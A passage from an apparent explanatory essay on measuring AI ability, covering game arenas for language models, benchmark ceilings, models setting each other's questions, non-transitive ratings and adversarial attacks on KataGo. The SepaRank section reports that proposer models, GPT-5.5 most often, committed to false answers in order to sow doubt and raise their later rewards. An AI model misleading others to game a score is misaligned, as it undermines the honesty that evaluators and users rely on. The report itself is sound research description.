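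Illegal moves followed a similar pattern. The best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game against every opponent, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged more than five and often more than ten. Most of the weaker models' retries came late in the game. A given model's number of retries also varied considerably with the strength of its opponent. Opponents help determine which positions a model faces, so even this measure is partly relative.

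Chess researchers developed ratings based on move quality to find out whether the best players of the past were as strong as those of today. Elo ratings cannot show this because they compare players only with their contemporaries. The average rating of the ten best active players rose from 2751 in July 2000 to 2794 in July 2014, but the players may have improved or the whole scale may have drifted upwards. Arpad Elo thought it futile to compare different eras with his ratings.

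Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate the possible moves in each position. They then modelled how likely a player of a given skill would be to choose each one:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{1/y_i}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much worse move $i$ is than the best move, in pawns. The researchers rescaled it so that an error counts for less when one side is already far ahead. The probability of the best move is $p_0$, and the probabilities must add up to 1. $s$ measures how well the player distinguishes good moves from slightly worse ones and is lower for better players, while $c$ measures how consistently the player avoids bad moves.

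For example, suppose there are three moves, $c$ is 0.5 and the values of $\delta$ are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The model then gives these probabilities:

| | Best move | 0.1 pawns worse | 0.4 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player ($s$ = 0.07) | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Weaker player ($s$ = 0.16) | 60% | 32% | 8% |

Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated close to 2700, 2600, 2500 and so on, and found the values of $s$ and $c$ that best described the moves at each level. The values changed smoothly with the ratings, so the researchers could estimate a player's rating from the moves without knowing the results or the opponents' ratings.

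They also compared games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. Players with the same rating played about equally well in each period, so ratings had inflated little or not at all. For the earliest period, they could find enough games only for players rated 2300 to 2600, so the thirty-year comparison does not cover the very best players.

Absolute and relative measures can rank players differently. In 2023, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman used engine assessments of decisive games in top events to rate past players at their peak. Magnus Carlsen came first with 2858, ahead of Garry Kasparov with 2821 and Bobby Fischer with 2802. Kaufman also estimated that the quality of play had risen by about 2.5 points a year, and adjusting for this put Fischer first with 2917. Carlsen probably played better moves, but Fischer was further ahead of his contemporaries.

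### What the engine has to get right

Judging moves provides much more data than judging results. Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional may play only 50 games in a year. If each game has 30 moves worth analysing, that is 1,500 decisions. These decisions are not all independent evidence, because consecutive moves often belong to one plan. Regan and Haworth acknowledge this, although their 2011 model treats a player's choices on different turns as independent.

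The engine also needs to be stronger than the players being evaluated. Regan and Haworth criticised an earlier study of world champions by Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko for relying on Crafty, a weaker engine, and for considering only the move played and the engine's top-ranked move. But at the search depth Regan and Haworth used, their own engine played at a level of about 2650 to 2700, below world champions rated around 2800, so when a champion found a better move than the engine did, their method counted it as an error.

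Modern engines have greatly reduced this problem. In course notes at the University at Buffalo, Regan supposes that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, even a perfect one. By the Elo formula, perfect play would then be rated at most about 200 points above Stockfish, which would put the top of the scale in the 3800s. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but an engine that close to perfect play would rarely mistake a human champion's better move for an error.

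Even with a stronger engine, converting moves to Elo points relies on games by rated people, and the conversion may not hold for players outside the range of that data. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+: Elo Ratings and Raw Metrics*, Regan reports that a straight line no longer gave the best fit between ratings and agreement with the engine once more games by players rated below 1600 became available. Language models also make mistakes that rated people rarely make, such as leaving their king in check, so a conversion based on human games may not suit them.

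Engine evaluations also assume strong replies. A player who knows that an opponent handles complicated positions badly might win by choosing a slightly inferior move that complicates the position, but the engine would mark that move as an error. A rating based on move quality depends less on the pool of opponents partly because it gives no credit for adapting to a particular opponent, which is one of the abilities a social test is supposed to measure.

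### Poker winnings add up to zero

Poker scores have a natural zero, which is the score of a player who breaks even. The models play two-player Texas Hold'em and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must make a bet called the big blind, and the score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. Both players start every hand with 100 big blinds, so earlier losses do not limit their bets.

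Each pair plays 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, these consist of 10,000 deals played twice, with the models swapping seats and cards. If model A wins 20 big blinds with a pair of aces and model B wins only 12 with the same cards, A comes out 8 ahead. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 900,000 hands with ten models:

| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | Place in chess (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
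| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 4 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best chess player, lost money at poker. It was too cautious, folding 44% of its hands when it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised. GPT-5.2 folded less than 8% of the time in the same situation.

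The scores add up to zero, apart from rounding, because every chip that one model wins comes from another. A model's score therefore depends on how much its opponents lose. Suppose three players have these results, in big blinds per 100 hands:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | +10 | +30 | +20 | +10 |
| B | −10 | | +90 | +40 | −10 |
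| C | −30 | −90 | | −60 | |

B leads because it wins so much from C. If C leaves, A and B both score lower and A takes the lead, although neither has changed how it plays.

GPT-5 mini played C's role in Game Arena. It lost an average of 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands to each of the other nine models, which raised their average score to about +10.5. Without GPT-5 mini, that average would be exactly 0. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the average amount from GPT-5 mini, removing those matches would lower its score from +12.8 to about +2.6.

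Grok 4 probably benefited more than most. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high score to large wins against those three. GPT-5.2's first place is more secure because it had a winning record against every opponent.

Average winnings also don't show whether a model won by learning about its opponent or simply by playing its cards better. The models play in batches of 100 hands, see the full history of the batch, and learn both players' private cards after each hand. Their instructions are to start from a sound general strategy and depart from it when an opponent shows a weakness. Comparing the early and late hands of each batch would help to separate the two abilities.

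### Combining ten games

In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues published a method for combining results from ten games, including chess, poker, draughts, bargaining and a word game for teams. Because chess points and big blinds cannot simply be added together, they reduce each episode to a win, a draw or a loss. An episode of poker is a batch of 100 hands, so a model that finishes slightly ahead gets the same credit as one that wins everything.

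Some games have many more episodes than others. The data contain 29,932 episodes of poker but only 8,838 of chess, so poker would otherwise count more than three times as much. To prevent this, the researchers give each episode a weight of $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of episodes of that game. They then choose the strengths $\gamma$ that maximise the product

$$\prod_{i \neq j} \left(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

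Here $w_{ij}$ is the weighted number of episodes that model $i$ won against model $j$, with a draw counting as half a win for each. This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, except that each game has the same total weight.

Counting only wins and losses prevents one very weak poker player from inflating everyone else's score. But it discards information that matters in games where both sides can gain. In the bargaining game, two models divide a set of items they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An excellent deal for both models can count as a draw, and so can a failure to agree. The combined rating therefore treats bargaining as a contest and gives no credit for finding a deal that benefits both sides.

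### The standings in November 2026

The latest ratings cover 39 models. Most of the data run to 11 November, but the poker data end on 8 October, before several of the newest models could take part. The table shows the top five models and the five that also appeared in the February chess tests.

| Model | All games | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1372 | |
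| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 439 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1245 | 412 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 178 | 1215 | 297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 177 | 831 | 363 |
| o3 | 165 | 931 | 333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 0 | 313 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87 | 542 | 209 |

Each game's ratings are measured from a separate reference point. The reference point for chess is now Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helps explain how o3's rating could fall from 1009 to 931 without o3 getting worse. GPT-5.2, the best poker player in the February tests, is now ninth of 28 in poker and 20th of 39 in chess.

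A rating gap also means something different in each column. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-5.2 corresponds to an expected score of 99% in chess but only 81% in the combined ratings. The combined figure is a kind of average and may not describe any particular game. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in six of the nine games it has played and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about completing squares.

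Despite such extremes, the overall order is fairly stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and each reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models. The top four models stayed the same under five of the six. Under the other, which gave equal weight to three categories of game instead of to each game, GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-6 Astra for fourth place. The standard method gives half the total weight to board games in which both players see everything, because they make up five of the ten games.

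When the researchers refitted the ratings with only the 26 models that had played all ten games, 5 of the 325 pairs of models changed order. The gaps in the newest models' records therefore do not seem to distort the ranking much.

### Fewer games for one-sided pairs

Playing every pair equally often becomes expensive as the pool grows. Eleven models form 55 pairs, while 39 form 741. Plomecka and colleagues therefore estimate how confident they can be about which model in each pair is stronger. Once this confidence $q$ exceeds 0.95, they reduce the planned number of games $T$ to

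$$T_{\text{eff}} = \left\lfloor \left(1 - \left(\frac{q - 0.95}{0.05}\right)^3\right) T \right\rfloor$$

For example, with 100 planned games and a confidence of 0.98, the target becomes 78. At a confidence of 1, no more games are needed. The method used 147,015 episodes instead of 384,200 and cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

The researchers tested the method on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other 40 times. Using less than a quarter of the games, it put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament and always found the same top five. Neither the method nor the full tournament could determine which model was best, since the top two were only 7 points apart, with an interval of −62 to 67. Like the schedules discussed earlier, the method preserves the order of the models better than the gaps between them.

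### Looking for social skill in the results

Plomecka and colleagues also try to identify the kinds of ability behind the ratings. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game demands each of six skills. For "social and mental-state reasoning", which includes bluffing, cooperation and predicting others, bargaining received 4.14, poker 4.07 and chess 0.67. A model gets a high score for a skill if it does well in games rated as demanding that skill.

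Results for individual games show differences that are lost in the combined rating. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 points apart overall. Opus 5 won 54 of their direct matches at four board games and lost 13. Sol won all eight of their chess games, took 118 of 200 batches of poker hands, and won eight bargaining episodes to Opus 5's two, with twelve draws. Sol therefore has the higher score for social reasoning.

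But that score comes from the researchers' opinions of the games, not from how the models played them. Poker also received 4.93 for reasoning under uncertainty, so a model that calculates odds well gets credit for social skill even if it ignores its opponent's habits. The models' profiles may also differ partly because they put their effort into different games. Sol wrote about twice as much reasoning per turn as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining, while Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much as Sol in the four board games it won.

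## Models that set each other's test questions

The main argument for relative scores is that a fixed test has a maximum score, while a contest gets harder as the competitors improve. Game Arena's organisers chose chess and poker for this reason. In 2026, several research groups applied the same argument to question-and-answer tests by having language models write the questions for each other.

### How ARC-AGI-3 reached its ceiling

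ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about six months. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players receive no instructions, so they must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. A model does well if it needs no more actions than that. The score is absolute because new models cannot change these human figures.

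*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% in November.

Both models achieved these scores on a setup adapted to their maker's software, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results on the standard setup that are much lower:

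| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapted setup but trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 points on the standard one. A ranking by absolute scores can therefore change with the test conditions, even though no model affects another's result. The test has reached its ceiling only on the adapted setup, where scores lie within 2.5 points of each other. Scores on the standard setup differ by more than 31 points.

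Part of the ceiling comes from the scoring. GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but no score can exceed 100%. If people needed 50 actions on every level, a model that needed 48 and one that needed 24 would both score 100%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) recommends scores that keep rising when a model beats the reference solution. That would let ARC-AGI-3 distinguish between models for longer, although each level has a shortest solution that no model can beat.

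The foundation responds by releasing new versions of the test, and Faisal reports that it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. A new version does reveal differences that the old one no longer shows. Ten models in ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra, score 35% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But a score on one version can't be converted into a score on the next, so the series doesn't form a single scale.

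### Whether absolute scores must have a ceiling

In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is inherent to absolute scales. Once AI systems surpass human experts, examiners may no longer know which questions are both hard and possible to check. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that hard questions often depend on knowledge that experts cannot write down as rules, and that experts may disagree about the answers.

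Hibbard's hierarchy of evaders is a counterexample in theory, since it is absolute and has no top level. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) offers a more practical one, describing how a weak model can generate problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than recovering them from their product. A problem's difficulty combines program length with the logarithm of running time, much like the complexity measure Schaul and colleagues used for games. The examiner can therefore place a problem on the scale before any system has solved it, and a small language model can check the answers.

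This reply works for problems with checkable answers. It doesn't help with problems such as difficult medical judgements, where nobody can generate the case and its correct answer together. The argument from ceilings is therefore convincing for fixed lists of questions and for open-ended expertise, but too strong as a claim about absolute scores in general.

Contests can have ceilings too. Perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and under Regan's assumption a perfect chess player would rate only about 200 points above Stockfish. Contests in which players set each other's questions leave more room for improvement, because a stronger player can always look for a harder question. Experiments are needed to show whether players find such questions.

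### Duels with answers a machine can check

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) is based on the public duels of 16th-century Italian mathematicians, who posed problems to each other. In each round, one language model writes a short Python function that returns true or false, along with an input that makes it return true. The other model sees only the function and has to find an input that works.

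For example, the function might return true for any whole number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly. The proposer could supply 83 as its solution, and the solver could answer 83 or 97. If the proposer's solution fails, the solver gets a point. If the proposer's solution works and the solver's fails, the proposer gets the point. If both work, the round is a draw.

Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds among 18 models and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, with Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed at 1000. These are five of the models:

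| Model | Rating | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1746 | 98.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1445 | 97.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1280 | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 739 | 89.3% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 20.8% | 0.1% |

The best solvers had also almost reached a ceiling, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came mainly from the puzzles they wrote. GPT-5.5 at low effort solved nearly as many puzzles as Claude Opus 4.7 but finished 541 points lower. A model can lose points only by failing to solve an opponent's puzzle or its own, so this version of GPT-5.5 must have lost many points by failing its own puzzles.

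*MathDuels* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics problems and also finds that writing problems and solving them are partly separate skills. Like The Token Games, it uses only questions whose answers a machine can check. This makes the results objective but excludes most questions about history, law or everyday judgement.

A question can be unfair even when its answer can be checked. For example, a proposer can multiply two very large primes and ask the solver to factor the product. The proposer already knows the factors, but the solver may not be able to find them in the time allowed. If the solver fails, the proposer wins the round because it had information the solver lacked, so the result is weak evidence of how well either model reasons.

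### How SepaRank scores a round

Han and colleagues at Princeton designed SepaRank to avoid both the unfair questions and the need for checkable answers. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. Several other models, the solvers, each report a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The proposer earns more when these probabilities are further apart, and the solvers earn more when they are accurate.

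An online summary of the paper, *measuring intelligence beyond human*, explains the scoring rule. If $m$ solvers report probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$ with mean $\bar{p}$, the proposer's reward is four times their variance:

$$P = \frac{4}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so the reward is at most 1. Each solver's loss is $(p_i - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the proposer committed to "yes" and 0 if it committed to "no". This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A solver minimises its expected loss by reporting the probability it actually assigns to "yes".

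Suppose five solvers give these probabilities:

| Solver | Probability of "yes" | Loss if the commitment is "yes" | Loss if the commitment is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The mean probability is 0.6. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.09, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.44. The proposer therefore earns 4 × 0.44 / 5, or about 0.35.

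A proposer earns nothing if every solver reports the same probability, as happens when the question is so easy that all of them are certain. It also happens with "What number am I thinking of?" or a question about the factors of an enormous number, provided the solvers recognise that they can only guess and all report 0.5. The proposer earns something when some solvers understand the question and others get it wrong with confidence.

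The proposer's reward does not depend on the answer $y$. In the example, the proposer receives 0.35 whether it committed to "yes" or "no", and the commitment only determines which solvers do well. If the true answer is "yes" and the proposer committed to "no", A and B take the largest losses because they answered correctly. SepaRank needs no outside judge because it treats the proposer's commitment as the correct answer.

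### Results for eleven models

Han and colleagues tested 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds. In every round, each model posed one question to five of the others. In one version of the contest, the models wrote Python programs that returned 0 or 1, and in the other they wrote questions in ordinary language. To save money, the researchers ran the models with as little reasoning as possible.

To combine the two roles, the researchers converted each round's results into standardised scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the field. They averaged each model's scores for proposing and solving, then added up these averages over the 20 rounds. In the program version, GPT-5.5 came first with 12.9, GPT-5.4 second with 9.7 and Qwen 3.7-Max third with 3.3, while GPT-4o mini came last with −6.9.

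The error bars are wide. Qwen 3.7-Max's score, for example, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.1. In the version with ordinary questions, the data could not separate the top two models. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* acknowledges these limits and calls the results preliminary.

The same account reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between the models' SepaRank results and their average scores on fixed benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

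### False commitments

In the program version, the researchers could run each program to check whether the proposer had committed to its true output. Proposers did so 87% of the time. The other 13% of questions earned their proposers 2.4 times as much as those with true commitments. GPT-5.5, the winner, made false commitments 41% of the time and sometimes used the same kind of program with a true commitment in one round and a false one in another.

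A false commitment cannot raise the reward for its own question, because that reward depends only on the probabilities the solvers report, and they report them without seeing the commitment. It can raise the proposer's reward on later questions, since all players see the history of past rounds. Suppose a program plainly returns 1. Three solvers trust the program and report 0.95, while two remember that similar programs came with false commitments and report 0.2. The proposer earns 0.54 for a question that would have earned nothing if all five had trusted the program.

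The figure of 2.4 may also have other causes. Some false commitments were probably unintentional mistakes about confusing programs, which would divide the solvers anyway. If all 11 models posed equally many questions, GPT-5.5 made more than a quarter of the false commitments, so its general skill at writing divisive questions would raise the average for false commitments overall.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best record as a solver but finished fifth because its cooperative style hurt its score as a proposer. It put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, and 97.5% of its commitments were true. The solvers usually agreed about its programs, so it scored poorly as a proposer.

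Some of this is social skill in the sense used by Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, because a player can do better by predicting the others. In a further test with more reasoning, one player had asked "Does 2 + 2 equal 4?" and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max reported 0.5 because that player was unpredictable. But the total score mixes this ability with factual knowledge, careful reading of code and willingness to mislead. A tester who wanted to measure reasoning alone could reject false commitments in the program version, but doing so with ordinary questions would require the outside judge that SepaRank was designed to avoid.

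### What agreement with fixed tests shows

The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that a relative measure can rank models in much the same order as absolute ones, without any human-written questions. The Token Games supports this with correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 between its ratings and five fixed benchmarks. Its tournament cost about $2,400, while the prize fund alone for the questions in one of those benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, was $500,000.

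With 11 models and no ties, 0.94 allows some disagreement. For example, one model could finish three places too low, moving three others up by one, while two other neighbours swap places. If the models were a random sample, a standard approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.98. The models also ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly.

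The two contests rank the strongest models differently, and these are the models for which fixed tests most need replacing. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by 301 points, and it stayed ahead in 97% of the resampled data. In SepaRank's program version, GPT-5.5 leads by a margin that would rarely arise by chance. The reversal may be because The Token Games ran both models at their highest reasoning setting and SepaRank ran them at the lowest, but the correlation doesn't show which order to trust.

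Agreement with fixed tests also cannot confirm that SepaRank works beyond human ability, because researchers can check for agreement only where the fixed tests still work. The sample questions are well within human ability. One asks whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does through French Guiana, and another asks whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's. Such questions separate models by exposing careless errors, so a question can earn a high reward without being difficult. Players also copied successful questions, and duplicates rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

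### Progress by every model at once

Standardised scores do not show improvement that all the models share. Suppose three solvers have average losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Their standardised scores are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. If all three losses halve, to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the scores stay the same. A laboratory could repeat SepaRank every year with the newest models and see similar totals each time, even if the models had improved greatly.

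Keeping an old model in the group helps only a little. If ten new models perform equally well and one old model trails them, the old one scores about −3.2 and each new one about +0.3, whether the gap is moderate or large. No model in a group of eleven can score more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, however hard the questions become.

The Token Games handles this better because its ratings are relative to Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku stays in the pool unchanged, the ratings of other models rise as they improve. Once newer models win every duel against Haiku, testers would need to add anchors of intermediate strength, like the graded chess engines.

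Testers could also save the checkable puzzles from one tournament and give them to every later model. The share each model solved would be an absolute score, and it would show progress by the whole field until the best models solved them all.

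## Go programs, rock-paper-scissors and ratings that break down

Ratings place agents on a single scale of skill, on the assumption that an agent that usually beats strong opponents will beat weak ones even more often. Results are non-transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of ratings can describe such a cycle, and each agent's score then depends on how many agents of each kind take part.

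### A second copy of scissors

Suppose three programs play each other. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins one match and loses one, so each averages 0.5. Then somebody enters a second copy of scissors:

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against second scissors | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
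| Paper | 1 | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Rock now leads and paper is last, although the added program plays exactly like one that was already there. With ten copies of scissors, rock would average 0.91 and paper 0.09.

Converting the results to Elo ratings makes the problem worse. With two copies of scissors, a Bradley–Terry fit puts rock about 92 points above scissors and paper about 92 points below. The Elo formula predicts from these ratings that rock will beat paper in 74% of games, but paper wins every time.

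### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split any table of match results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they cannot. They start by converting each win probability $p_{ij}$ into log-odds:

$$a_{ij} = \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

An even match has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance of winning has log-odds of 1, and a 99% chance has log-odds of 4.6. Agent $i$'s rating $r_i$ is its average log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting 0 for itself. The log-odds are then

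$$a_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

The difference in ratings is the transitive part and the remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. Ratings predict every match correctly only if the log-odds around each group of three agents add up to zero:

$$a_{ij} + a_{jk} + a_{ki} = 0$$

For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time, because the log-odds around the loop must sum to zero (1 + 1 − 2 = 0). If A beats C only 73% of the time, the sum is 1. The order is still clear, but no set of ratings gives the right percentages. In rock-paper-scissors, if each winning move succeeds 99% of the time, which keeps the log-odds finite, the sum is 13.8. All three ratings are 0, so the results are entirely cyclic.

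Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Three of these eight programs had beaten each other in a circle. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual result | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
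|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended version gives each agent two more numbers, $x$ and $y$, and adds $x_i y_j - y_i x_j$ to the difference in ratings, which lets it represent a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and their $(x, y)$ points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2.3, the added term is 4.6 in favour of the right winner in every match.

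The extension improves predictions, but a pool with cycles still has no obvious order. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that somebody can also still manipulate these ratings by adding copies of agents.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues weight the opponents before averaging so that copies of an agent don't distort the scores. They imagine two players who each choose a mixture of agents from the pool. The payoff is the log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's score, called its Nash average, is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

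With one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, the equilibrium gives each a weight of 1/3. A player who used more rock would lose to one who used more paper. When the second copy of scissors joins, the two copies share the old weight, so the weights become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The calculation for rock is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-4.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4.6) = 0$$

Paper and both copies of scissors also score 0. A plain average of the log-odds would give rock +1.15 and paper −1.15. In the original example, where the winner always wins, rock's weighted win rate stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.67.

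Under Nash averaging, scores no longer depend on how many copies of each agent are in the pool, but they still depend on which agents are in it. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, players can also choose a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. The well gets the same results as rock against paper and scissors, and it also beats rock, so the equilibrium moves rock's weight to the well. Rock's score falls from 0 to −1.53, while the other three score 0. In a pool with no cycles, the best agent gets all the weight and every other agent's score depends only on its results against that agent, so adding a new best agent would change every score.

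A small change in win rates can also cause a large change in the method's ratings. In an example based on one from Balduzzi and colleagues, X beats Y 82% of the time and Y beats Z 82% of the time, while X and Z are almost even. If Z wins 50.5% of its games against X, all three agents tie at 0. If Z wins 49.5%, X gets all the weight and Y drops to −1.51, far behind the other two. An evaluator would need tens of thousands of games between X and Z to tell these cases apart.

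Balduzzi and colleagues applied the same idea to agents tested alone. One imaginary player chooses agents, and the other chooses tasks on which those agents do badly. The data were published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games. Programs beat the human on a plain average, but the human tied with the best of them under Nash averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs of the time.

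This turns absolute scores into relative ones, because the weight of each Atari game depends on the other agents, even though an agent's score on that game doesn't. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* also objects that, in practice, the equilibrium may use only a few tasks and leave the rest of the data unused, and that the evaluator has no way to give important tasks more weight.

### KataGo and its adversaries

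The most striking cycle involves KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could also use that copy's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

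KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, which researchers measure in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimated that with 512 visits KataGo would be rated about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human player. With 4,096 visits, which should make it stronger still, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. Even with ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games.

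The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public Go server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. If only its games against KataGo counted, the Elo formula would rate the adversary about 620 points higher than KataGo.

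The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding it. KataGo misjudges such rings: it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones. A human player with a few months' experience could often save those stones.

KataGo earned its high rating by beating the opponents in its rating pool, but none of them had looked for this weakness. Wang and colleagues believe that no one had exploited it in the three years since KataGo's release, despite its many users. They also had to assume that results were transitive to estimate the rating, because they compared KataGo with people through a chain of other programs.

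People can learn the trick too. A Go expert among the researchers studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, sometimes after giving it a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone head start against KataGo and won two games to one. Shin planned to avoid fights and secure territory in the deciding game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The conditions and versions of KataGo differed, but knowing KataGo's weakness seems to have helped much more than being the world's top-ranked player.

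### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with rings of stones to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but researchers could train new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

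| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
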